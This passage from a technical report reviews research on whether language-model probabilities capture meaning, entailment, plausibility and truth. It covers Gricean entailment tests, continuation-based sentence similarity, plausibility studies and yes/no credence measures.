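The simple probe's accuracy also depended on which pairs the training data included. It was 50.5% when Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 design on pairs a=b alone, 92.7% when they added a=a and b=b, and 98.8% when they also added the reversed pairs b=a. People hardly ever write "Corgis are Corgis", so ordinary text contains few such repetitions, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a small share would be enough. Merrill and colleagues' entailment test has a similar difficulty, because it relies on the probability of the same sentence appearing twice in a row.

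### Lois Lane and Superman

English is not strongly transparent, partly because of belief reports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent, but Lois doesn't know this, so it is natural to say that she doesn't believe that Clark Kent can fly. Swapping two names for the same thing usually doesn't change whether a sentence is true. For example, Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. But replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" after "Lois believes that" seems to turn a truth into a falsehood, which philosophers call *referential opacity*.

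Wu and colleagues prove that a language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent if a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts in their contexts. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" had the same meaning in every context, two belief reports that differed only in which name they used would be built from parts with the same meanings, so they would have to mean the same thing.

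Wu and colleagues then tested the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT, which had been trained on ordinary English. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" counted as different, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. A probe got all such pairs right, but it could do so just by recognising verbs like "want". They therefore joined a clause of each kind into one longer sentence and changed the wording in only one clause, so that the verbs alone no longer determined the answer. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT.

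Both models are now far out of date, so these results are not evidence that current models fail. The labels are also debatable. The two sentences about Lao have different truth conditions too if truth conditions are defined by possible worlds, since Laos could have had another official language. Philosophers disagree about whether swapping names in a belief report changes its truth, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the failure "apparent". The experimenters could settle such questions in the language of logic by choosing its rules.

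### Meaning that the words leave open

Context can also lie outside the text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a ceiling on how often anyone can recover what a speaker means from an utterance alone. They split the uncertainty that remains after hearing the utterance into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. If a word means one thing in half of its contexts and another in the rest, a listener who knows only the word can't be right more than half of the time, no matter how much training data there is.

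They checked the ceiling on six artificial languages, each with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 utterances. In all six, the utterance and context together determine the meaning, but the languages differ in how much the utterance alone reveals. Networks trained on pairs of utterances and meanings always stayed below the ceiling, as they had to, because the ceiling is a proven upper bound. It can be far above the best possible score. In a language with ten meanings where every utterance leaves two equally likely, the ceiling is about 86%, while the best possible score is 50%.

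Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and language models usually have access to it. The theorem therefore limits what a model can infer from an isolated utterance, and it equally limits a person who reads only that utterance. The theorem concerns what speakers intend, which may differ from the truth conditions of the sentence they use.

### Corpora that contain falsehoods

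The training equations in the language of logic were all true, but real corpora also contain false statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on texts that each make two statements, such as one about the capital of a country and one about somebody's nationality. In 99% of the texts both statements were true, and in the other 1% the capital and the nationality were both replaced with random ones.

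The model memorised the true answers within the first 1,000 batches of training, and at that stage predicted them even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, its internal states began to separate true texts from false ones, and at roughly the same time it began to give the true second answer less probability after a false first statement. This prediction is correct because, in this corpus, one false statement makes another more likely. A model can therefore have memorised a fact and still give it a low continuation probability because of the preceding text. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3, a model trained on ordinary text, which gave the right answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

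They also looked for evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, and found that events labelled "certain-false" occur together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event gets this label when the article presents it as not having happened. A truthful report that a strike did not take place therefore contains a "certain-false" event, so the finding doesn't show that false *statements* cluster.

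In that artificial corpus, the true answer was also by far the most frequent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed this advantage by training models on 5,000 mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem in another. Krestnikov divided the probability a model assigned to the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%.

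With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. With consistent errors it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the correct and wrong solutions were the same length. So the model modestly favored correct solutions over random errors, but did not favor them over consistent ones. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem, where the model scored 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

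The preference looks much stronger under a more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one: the same model favoured the correct solution over a random error in 87.4% of cases. But a model could get a perfect score on this measure after learning only that half of all solutions are correct and that the other half are split evenly among ten errors. It would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct solution would always be more probable. Competition between strings usually makes the probabilities of true sentences too low, but here it makes a model look more truthful than it is. The same problem can affect any experiment that compares a true sentence with one of many possible false ones.

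### From artificial to natural text

Researchers programmed the process that generated the text in each artificial corpus, but nobody knows the process that generates natural text. People don't produce falsehoods by replacing answers at random, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that real facts also constrain one another. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. If an entailment test that works on simulated Gricean writers fails on English, the model's probabilities for rare texts may be inaccurate, or real writers may not be Gricean. Another artificial corpus can't show which, because its designers would again have to decide how its writers behave.

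## Measurements on trained models and on human text

English text is a harder case for the entailment test than the output of simulated Gricean writers. In 2024 Merrill and colleagues applied the test to trained models and English sentences. It distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. If speakers avoid redundancy, an entailed sentence should be a less likely continuation than one that doesn't follow, but it was usually more likely.

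### The entailment test on English sentences

In theory, the test's score for a sentence y after x should be zero if x entails y, higher if y adds information, and far lower if y contradicts x.

Merrill and colleagues used RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, four collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers had helped to build. The collections range from 2,490 to 392,702 pairs. Each pair has a label for whether the first sentence entails the second, and they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single class. They also generated five smaller sets from templates, each set covering one construction. They took the probabilities from the smallest and largest models of six families: GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and the chat version of Llama 2. The models range from 117 million to 70 billion parameters and date from 2019 to 2023.

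They measured success with ROC-AUC, which is the chance, in per cent, that the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen entailed pair against a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. Guessing gets 50. ROC-AUC doesn't require a cutoff between entailment and non-entailment, but a good result doesn't provide one either. Because the test did so badly in its original direction, they reported the ROC-AUC for the reversed test, which counts a *higher* score as a sign of entailment.

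On all four broad collections, the reversed test did better than both chance and a baseline that used only length. Contradictions alone could have caused this, since they should score far below zero even in theory. But when Merrill and colleagues left out the contradictions and compared entailed pairs only with neutral ones, the direction was still reversed.

The results for the five constructions were mixed.

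| Construction | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | Original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | Mostly original |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed | Some of the crops failed | None of the crops failed | Reversed |
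| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | Reversed |

Not all of the reversals count against the original theory. "None of the crops failed" contradicts "All of the crops failed", so the theory also gives it a very low score. A model could give "Liam baked Noah" a low probability just because the sentence is so odd. The passives are more informative, because both candidates are ordinary sentences of the same form and each repeats one of the two names.

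The reversed pattern on the broad collections was stronger in models that predict ordinary text better, and it grew during training. In copies of Pythia-12b saved at many points in its training, ROC-AUC on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI rose sharply at about the same time, after roughly a billion tokens (less than half a per cent of its training), and continued to improve afterwards. Models therefore acquire whatever the test measures as they learn to predict text.

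As another check on the direction, Merrill and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled pairs, using only the four log probabilities in the score as inputs. The learned weights for p(xy) and p(x#), where # marks the end of the text, were about equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the reversed test. The weights for p(yy) and p(y#) were mostly smaller and less consistent. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to rely less on those terms because the models tend to copy from their context and therefore overestimate how likely a sentence is to follow itself.

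The reversal weakens the case that entailment can be recovered from text alone. The original theorem gave a formula that requires no labelled examples. The probabilities do contain information about entailment, but the reversed test needs examples already labelled for entailment to show which direction to use, and the direction that is right for "or" is wrong for passives.

### How often people write what they have already implied

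Merrill and colleagues tested whether real writers avoid redundancy by searching six collections of text for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them. Two classifiers, one based on T5 and the other on RoBERTa, judged each case. The researchers kept the cases on which both classifiers agreed and removed the mistakes by hand. The table gives the percentage of sentences that counted as entailed.

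| Source | T5 | RoBERTa | Both | Both, after checking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.47 | 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Books | 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Reuters news | 0.64 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.53 | 1.78 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 1.63 | 8.16 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Multi-News | 2.11 | 2.82 | 2.11 | 1.88 |

The classifiers often disagreed, most of all on Yahoo! Answers. Merrill and colleagues treat the last column as a lower bound because requiring agreement discards any entailment that only one classifier found.

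For comparison, Merrill and colleagues estimated how often a Gricean speaker would write an entailed sentence. They assumed that every entailed sentence has an equally long alternative that conveys 10 nats of information, where each nat makes the alternative *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the entailed sentence. The entailed sentence should then have a probability of at most 1/e¹⁰, which they round to 10⁻⁵, or 0.001%. The exact figure is nearer 0.005%, but the rates in the table are still about 50 to 400 times as high.

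This estimate assumes that speakers weigh information at full strength, with α = 1 in the formula for Gricean speakers. With α = 0.5 the limit would be 1/e⁵, or 0.67%, and four of the six collections would fall below it. A weaker preference for informative sentences than the estimate assumes could therefore explain the rates alone. But it can't explain why entailed sentences are *more* likely than others, because even a weak preference for informative sentences would make them less likely.

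A rate of around 1% could still explain the reversal, because only a few short sentences follow from a given passage, while countless others would add something to it. Each sentence that follows from the passage can therefore be more likely than a typical sentence that adds something, even if writers nearly always write one that adds something.

Of the entailed sentences, 44% repeated something and 36% were summaries or conclusions. These percentages match 20 and 16 out of 45, so the sample was probably small. For example, one Yelp reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another listed what was wrong with some oysters and ended by saying they were disappointed. A Wikipedia article argued that a fossil reptile, *Glaucosaurus*, was neither a therapsid nor a carnivore and concluded that it was very likely an edaphosaur. That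 conclusion follows only for a reader who knows that the animal had to belong to one of two groups, so the passage doesn't entail it under the possible-worlds definition. Both the corpus study and the test therefore deal with a looser relation, closer to what a sensible reader would infer.

### Noise, explanations and inaccurate probabilities

People may repeat themselves because listeners miss things. Merrill and colleagues model this with a noise-tolerant speaker, who assumes that the listener has some probability of missing each sentence. Such a speaker has a reason to say important things twice, and the original test does not work on the resulting texts.

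Repeating the first sentence in every term can repair the test. If a listener misses each sentence with probability 0.1, independently, the chance of missing all five copies is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. After five copies the listener almost certainly knows x, and y is informative only if it adds something to x. If noise caused the reversal, the repaired test should work in the original direction. On RTE and MNLI it still worked in reverse, and it separated the pairs better than before. Merrill and colleagues then put blank spaces between the sentences instead of extra copies. This improved the results nearly as much, so the gain probably came from the additional tokens, which give the network more steps of computation.

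Their second proposal is that a sentence can make a later one easier to process. In the original theory, the cost of a sentence is the same wherever it occurs. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which hearing x first lowers the cost of y. The score then becomes

score = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E(x, y) is the score from the original theory, which is zero for an entailment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Δ(y, y) is always 4. An entailed conclusion that x explains well might have E = 0 and Δ(x, y) = 3, for a score of −1. A neutral sentence might have E = 1 and Δ(x, y) = 0.5, for a score of −2.5. The entailed sentence now has the higher score, as in the measurements.

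This account predicts that irrelevant material in the first text should lower the score of an entailed sentence, because it makes the explanation less helpful. For example, a sentence about James living in Tokyo could be added to "Olivia lives in Paris", which entails "Olivia lives in France". In all of the models with about 70 billion parameters, the score fell as more such sentences were added, but the results for smaller models were inconsistent. Merrill and colleagues call this weak evidence.

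The account might also explain the exception for connectives. "I saw James or Olivia" introduces somebody whom "I saw James" didn't mention, so hearing "I saw James" first can do little to prepare the listener for it. But the original direction also mostly worked when "At least one of the crops failed" followed "At least two of the crops failed", which introduces nothing new. More basically, the account has no independent measure of Δ, so one can explain a reversed result by assuming that Δ is large and an unreversed result by assuming that it is small.

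Both proposals assume that the models' probabilities match how people write. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the probabilities could produce the reversal regardless of how people write. Overestimating p(yy) can't be the whole explanation, since the learned weights were also reversed for p(xy) and p(x#), which involve no exact repetition. But a model that overestimates repetition might also overestimate the probability of sentences that merely share words with the preceding text, as entailed sentences often do. The baseline for length doesn't rule this out. The passives are some evidence against it, because "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" repeat the same amount of "Olivia saw Mia", though Mia is mentioned last.

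### Comparing sentences by their continuations

The entailment test measures how likely one particular sentence is to follow another. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) instead compares everything that might follow each of two sentences. Under the theory that a sentence's meaning is its continuations, this comparison measures how close the two sentences are in meaning. The paper used ordinary next-token predictors without further training.

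They give each continuation t of a sentence u a score M(t | u). For a continuation of m tokens, this is the product of the m token probabilities raised to the power 1/m, so that long continuations don't score lower just for being long. The distance between two sentences u and v is the average difference between the logarithms of their scores:

d(u, v) = average of |log M(t | u) − log M(t | v)|.

The model generates half of the continuations in the average after u and half after v. Suppose there is one of each. The first scores 0.5 after u and 0.4 after v, and the second scores 0.2 after u and 0.3 after v. The logarithms of these scores differ by 0.22 for the first continuation and 0.41 for the second, so the distance is their average, about 0.31. If every continuation had the same score after both sentences, the distance would be zero.

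Liu and colleagues could not enumerate all possible continuations, so they sampled 20 for each sentence, each of at most 20 tokens. They compared the distances with human similarity ratings for sentence pairs from seven standard datasets. The table shows the average rank correlation with the ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Model and method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, probability distribution of the next token only | 22.4 |
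| Falcon-7B, probability of the two sentences in a row | 33.5 |
| Falcon-7B, probability of one sentence given the other | 47.5 |
| GPT-2, distance between continuations | 49.3 |
| Falcon-7B, distance between continuations | 65.7 |
| LLaMA-33B, distance between continuations | 66.6 |

The next token alone reveals little because "The" is likely to follow almost anything. The probability of one sentence given the other works better, but two sentences with the same meaning may not often follow each other. GPT-2 with continuations beat every baseline that used the much larger Falcon-7B. A model trained specifically to compare sentences still did better, at 76.3.

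### Similar continuations can follow contradictory sentences

A high correlation with similarity ratings does not show that continuations capture truth conditions, because the raters were not judging truth conditions. For example, "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Mondays" contradict each other, but texts about ticket prices, the building or the collection can follow either. Only a few continuations, such as advice to come on a Monday, fit one and not the other. Because the distance is an average over a small sample, those few may hardly affect it.

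Sentences with the same truth conditions can also have very different continuations. An English sentence and its French translation, for example, are usually followed by text in different languages. Punctuation also affects continuations. Liu and colleagues added a full stop to sentences that lacked one, because a model would otherwise often continue the same sentence instead of starting a new one. This raised Falcon-7B's average from 60.1 to 65.7, although a full stop doesn't change a sentence's truth conditions.

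They found a similar problem when they applied the method to LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text. The model usually wrote a caption after an image but continued unpredictably after a caption, so an image and its own caption had different continuations. Adding instructions that made the model describe the image in both cases raised the correlation with people's ratings from 57.1 to 67.6. The distance thus depends on what kind of text usually comes next, as well as on what the input describes.

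Entailment is not symmetric, so Liu and colleagues could not detect it with a distance alone. For each continuation, they took the lower of its scores after u and after v. If these lower scores are closer to v's scores than to u's, v's continuations lie mostly within u's, and they infer that u entails v. They tested this on pairs from the SNLI dataset in which one sentence was known to entail the other, so the task was only to identify the direction. LLaMA-13B was right on 63.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

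This is the opposite direction from continuation semantics, in which every text that can *consistently* follow the specific sentence can also follow the general one. Liu and colleagues use the example "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking", which entails "A dog is barking". A writer can continue the second sentence by saying that the dog is called Spot, but that would contradict the first. Liu and colleagues argue for the opposite direction because people often continue a sentence with its consequences, such as not being able to sleep. Whatever follows from "A dog is barking" also follows from the sentence about Cody, which has further consequences of its own.

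They concede that many continuations are not consequences, but think that consequences are common enough to determine the result. The modest accuracy is consistent with this, but also with a simpler explanation. A specific sentence is usually longer than a general one that it entails, and gives the model more information. That could raise the scores of related continuations whether or not they are consequences.

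For single words, Liu and colleagues had to reverse the direction of the comparison. They assumed that "animal" fits into most contexts where "dog" does, so they expected the contexts of the specific word to lie within those of the general one. Their models were right on 63% to 68% of 166 word pairs. The direction of the comparison that indicates entailment is therefore opposite for words and sentences, and choosing it requires an assumption about how people write.

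### Plausible, possible and true

The probability of a single sentence could still be a useful measure of plausibility. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), Keller and Lapata showed in 2003 that probabilities estimated from a large web corpus had a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's plausibility judgements for common word pairs. Language models now allow the same comparison for whole sentences. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* found that comparing log probabilities identified the more plausible sentence in a pair more reliably than asking the model directly.

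Such experiments nearly always use pairs that differ in a word or two. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that when two sentences mean nearly the same thing, a difference in their probabilities can reflect grammar because most other influences are equal. Those influences vary between unrelated sentences. When Hu and colleagues ignored the pairing in 280,000 English and Chinese pairs, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. The same problem affects plausibility, since a long sentence about something ordinary can easily be less probable than a short absurd one.

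Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that even well-matched pairs can mislead. Earlier experiments had mostly compared an impossible event with a typical one, so a model could succeed just by preferring typical events. Michaelov and colleagues varied three properties separately: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the last word is related to the rest of the sentence. Their sentences about the discovery of a cure for a disease show the difference:

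- The doctor is possible, typical and related.
- The guest is possible but neither typical nor related.
- The medication is impossible but related.
- The stamp is impossible and unrelated.

The study tested 35 pretrained-only models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on 154 English sentence pairs of each kind. With pairs like "doctor" and "stamp", the models gave the possible sentence a higher probability most of the time. With pairs like "guest" and "medication", every model scored at or below chance, and on average the models preferred the impossible sentence more often than not. The same happened with 57 Mandarin pairs.

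Michaelov and colleagues followed ten sizes of Pythia through training and found steady improvement on every comparison except this one, where performance never rose above chance and, if anything, was worse in the larger models. A preference for related words usually helps a model predict text, so training is unlikely to remove it. All of the impossible sentences give a lifeless object a role that only a living thing can have, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of impossibility. Still, a proxy for truth should not make these errors, because a sentence about an impossible event has zero probability of being true.

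The models may nevertheless represent the difference internally. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). They recorded a model's internal states for matched sentences and averaged the differences between each pair of categories. In models with at least two billion parameters, classifying new sentences with these averages was at least as accurate as using sentence probability, and sometimes much more accurate.

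Lepori and colleagues also used both measures to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table gives their examples for Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters.

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from sentence probability | Predicted from internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
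| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes going five hours without sleep from going five years without it. A model's internal states distinguish the two much better, so a poor result with probabilities doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

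Even a perfect measure of plausibility would not measure truth. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probabilities that language models assign to the final words of true, false, fictional and invented statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. True and false statements generally had the highest probabilities, followed by fictional ones, and then invented ones that the models were unlikely to have encountered. This order follows how familiar the material is, so a false statement about a real city can easily be more probable than a statement that is true within a novel.

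### What newer models have changed

Nobody seems to have repeated the reversed entailment test or the comparison of continuations on the models of 2025 and 2026, which are far more capable than Llama 2 or Falcon. Such studies need the probabilities of arbitrary strings, which are easiest to get from models with public weights. Some recent work addresses the same questions with newer open models, but those models are also well behind the best systems.

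Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested twelve pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. After "A computer is not an", a small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because so many other words could come next. To try to correct for this competition, they raised each word's probability according to the number of plausible alternatives, and interpreted the result as the probability that the word is an acceptable continuation. They then checked whether these values followed simple logical rules.

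A rule counted as satisfied if the model did better than it would by giving every continuation a value of 0.5. One rule was that exactly one of a statement and its negation should be acceptable, as with "a golden retriever is a dog" and "a golden retriever is not a dog". The models satisfied this rule on only 16% to 23% of examples. For incompatible locations, such as Paris being in France and Paris being in Germany, the figure was between 9% and 32%.

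The results for implication got worse as model size increased. For example, if "a golden retriever is a dog" is acceptable, then "a golden retriever is a mammal" should be too. The table shows the results for Gemma 3. The last column comes from a separate analysis of the same kind of example.

| Parameters | Implication satisfied better than chance | General word, such as "mammal", had the higher value |
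|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 79.7% | 64.7% |
| 1 billion | 65.1% | 49.5% |
| 4 billion | 50.8% | 34.7% |
| 12 billion | 45.2% | 30.1% |

If these probabilities measured truth, "mammal" would never be less probable than "dog", because every dog is a mammal. In the largest of these models, it was less probable about 70% of the time. This is probably because people who write about golden retrievers call them dogs far more often than mammals, and larger models reproduce this habit more accurately. If so, a model's probabilities become a worse guide to truth as the model gets better at predicting text.

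Part of the decline may also come from the scoring. Richardson and colleagues treat "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, as in textbook logic. A model that gives "dog" a value of 0.1 therefore satisfies "if dog, then mammal" with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever value it gives "mammal". This is above the chance level of 0.75, so a small model can pass because it fails to classify golden retrievers as dogs. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

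Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested directly how well model scores separate true statements from false ones, using 48,680 statements in eight languages. Among the scores based only on how likely the model was to produce the statement, the best had a ROC-AUC of 72.5 in English and the weakest 55.2. The best average over all eight languages was 64.4. True statements therefore tend to be more probable than false ones, but when one true and one false English statement are picked at random, even the best of these scores ranks the false one higher more than a quarter of the time.

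They then compared two probabilities of the same statement, one after an introduction that described it as factual and the other after one that described it as non-factual:

log p(statement | factual) − log p(statement | non-factual).

Rare words and awkward phrasing lower both probabilities, so comparing the two cancels much of their effect. The comparison raised the ROC-AUC to 77.8 in English and to 68.9 on average. Like the matched pairs in the plausibility experiments, it holds influences other than truth constant.

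Srey and colleagues also converted the difference into a probability that the statement is true, and checked its calibration. In Hindi, this probability was off by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 16 in English. But its ROC-AUC in Hindi was 58.1, slightly above the 50 expected from guessing. These results are compatible because, when half of the statements in a collection are true, giving every statement a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

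## Asking a model whether a sentence is true

The scores in the previous section measured how likely a model is to write a sentence, so rare words and awkward phrasing lowered them whether or not the sentence was true. Version (d) of the proxy avoids much of this effect by putting the sentence into a question, such as "Is it true that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso?", and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The result is supposed to be a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

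### Comparing "yes" with "no"

The simplest formula divides the probability of "yes" by the total for both answers:

credence = p(yes | question) / (p(yes | question) + p(no | question)).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Claim | Probability of writing the claim | "Yes" | "No" | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 10⁻⁸ | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Paris is in Germany | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
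| Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

As a string, the falsehood about Paris is ten thousand times as probable as the truth about Ouagadougou, which is longer and contains rarer words. The credences correctly rank the truth higher. The claim's length and rare words no longer distort the comparison because the claim is now part of the context. The model may assign the question a very low probability, but that affects "yes" and "no" equally, and the answers are always the same two short words.

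Dividing by the total also corrects for the probability that goes to responses other than "yes" and "no". This probability is 0.40 in the last row and 0.20 in the first, so without the division the claim about Ouagadougou would look less credible for that reason alone. But the division can't correct a general tendency to answer "yes", or "no", regardless of the claim.

### Different wordings of one answer

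When a question has more possible answers, different strings again compete for probability. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, somebody wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that is not among the options. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may get a higher probability. Similarly, when the question was which nation in North America is the most populous, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

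Their remedy is to divide the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0002. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely and "puddle" only 20 times, so the method picks "whirlpool bath". On a set of common-sense questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 61.0% to 66.7%. The method can rank answers, but its ratios aren't probabilities, so it doesn't give a credence.

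Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning does give one. The next table shows invented probabilities for two models' answers to the question about North America.

| Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Mexico | Mexico |
| 0.25 | USA | USA |
| 0.22 | United States | Canada |
| 0.13 | the United States | Cuba |
| 0.10 | America | Guatemala |

For model A, the most probable string is "Mexico", but the probabilities of the four names for the United States add up to 0.70. Grouping strings with the same meaning therefore changes the answer from Mexico to the United States, and also changes the confidence. No two of model B's strings have the same meaning, so grouping has no effect on its result.

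Entropy expresses the difference in a single number. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers, and it is zero when one answer has all the probability. Both models have an entropy of 2.22 bits over strings. Over meanings, model A has only 0.88 bits, while model B still has 2.22. Researchers call entropy over meanings *semantic entropy*, and Dixon notes that it can help detect hallucinations, because a model that makes up an answer often gives a different one each time. But semantic entropy measures only how much a model's answers agree with one another, so it is also zero for a model that always gives the same false answer.

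Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) automate the grouping in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many answers to each question and have a second language model reduce each answer to a short standard form, so "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris".

### A definition of credence and some doubts about it

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn the comparison of answers into a definition. They start from what they call the Minimal Assent Connection: a model minimally assents to a claim *p* if "yes" is probable enough after "Is it the case that *p*?" The probability of "yes" alone would be too low as a credence, because a model can also assent with "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all such responses to get as(*p*), and those of all the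 ways to dissent to get ds(*p*). The credence is

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.06 to "yeah", 0.04 to "indeed", 0.12 to "no" and 0.03 to "never". It assigns 0.15 to a refusal to discuss the matter and 0.10 to everything else. Then as(*p*) is 0.60 and ds(*p*) is 0.15, so the credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. Using only "yes" and "no" would give 0.50 / 0.62, or 0.81. Hofweber and colleagues call this the Yes-No approximation and say that its accuracy is an empirical question for each model.

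Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the same three measures in turn, the probability of "yes", the sum and the ratio, and reject them all. They object that the ratio ignores answers such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" without good reason, since these express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do. But including them would mix two scales. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, nobody knows how to combine the two into one number.

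Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged answers when defining a model's credence. A speaker should say "I am certain" only with a very high credence, and one can't check whether a model follows this rule if its hedges help to define its credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that *p*" as "*p*, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half. This works for expressions of certainty but not for "probably not", which contains no plain "no". Suppose a model answers "probably not" with probability 0.85, "yes" with 0.10 and "no" with 0.01. By the definition, its credence is 0.10 / 0.11, or 0.91, even though it usually answers "probably not". Instructing the model to answer only "yes" or "no" would avoid such cases, but Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to change the prompt, so that the definition applies to every model in the same way.

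The credence also changes with the temperature setting. A credence of 0.75 at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.63 at 2. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a non-arbitrary choice. They see no similar way to choose between the equivalent questions "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", which can give different probabilities.

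Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences. The rest of this section is about whether the ratio is useful as evidence about the world, which is a separate question from whether it measures a real belief.

### Why the same evidence gives different numbers

Continuation probabilities depend on the exact wording of the prompt, and prompts with the same information often have different continuations in ordinary text. For example, people may ask "Is it really true that …?" mostly about dubious claims, in which case "no" will follow that question more often than it follows a neutral one.

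Dixon's framework, published in July 2026, tries to get from such unstable probabilities to the probability of a state of the world. Grouping was enough in the example of the patient from the start of the report, where rewording the prompt only moved probability between two phrases for the same state. It doesn't help when the total for a state changes, or when that total is stable but wrong, so Dixon adds further steps:

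1. Calculate the probability of each complete phrase. In the example these are 0.45 for "urgent review", 0.15 for "immediate escalation", 0.25 for "routine follow-up", 0.10 for "insufficient information" and 0.05 for everything else.
2. Assign each phrase to a state with a *semantic map* fixed in advance. This gives 0.60 for urgent, 0.25 for routine and 0.10 for insufficient information.
3. Divide by the total for the three states, 0.95, to get 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. Record the missing 0.05 separately.
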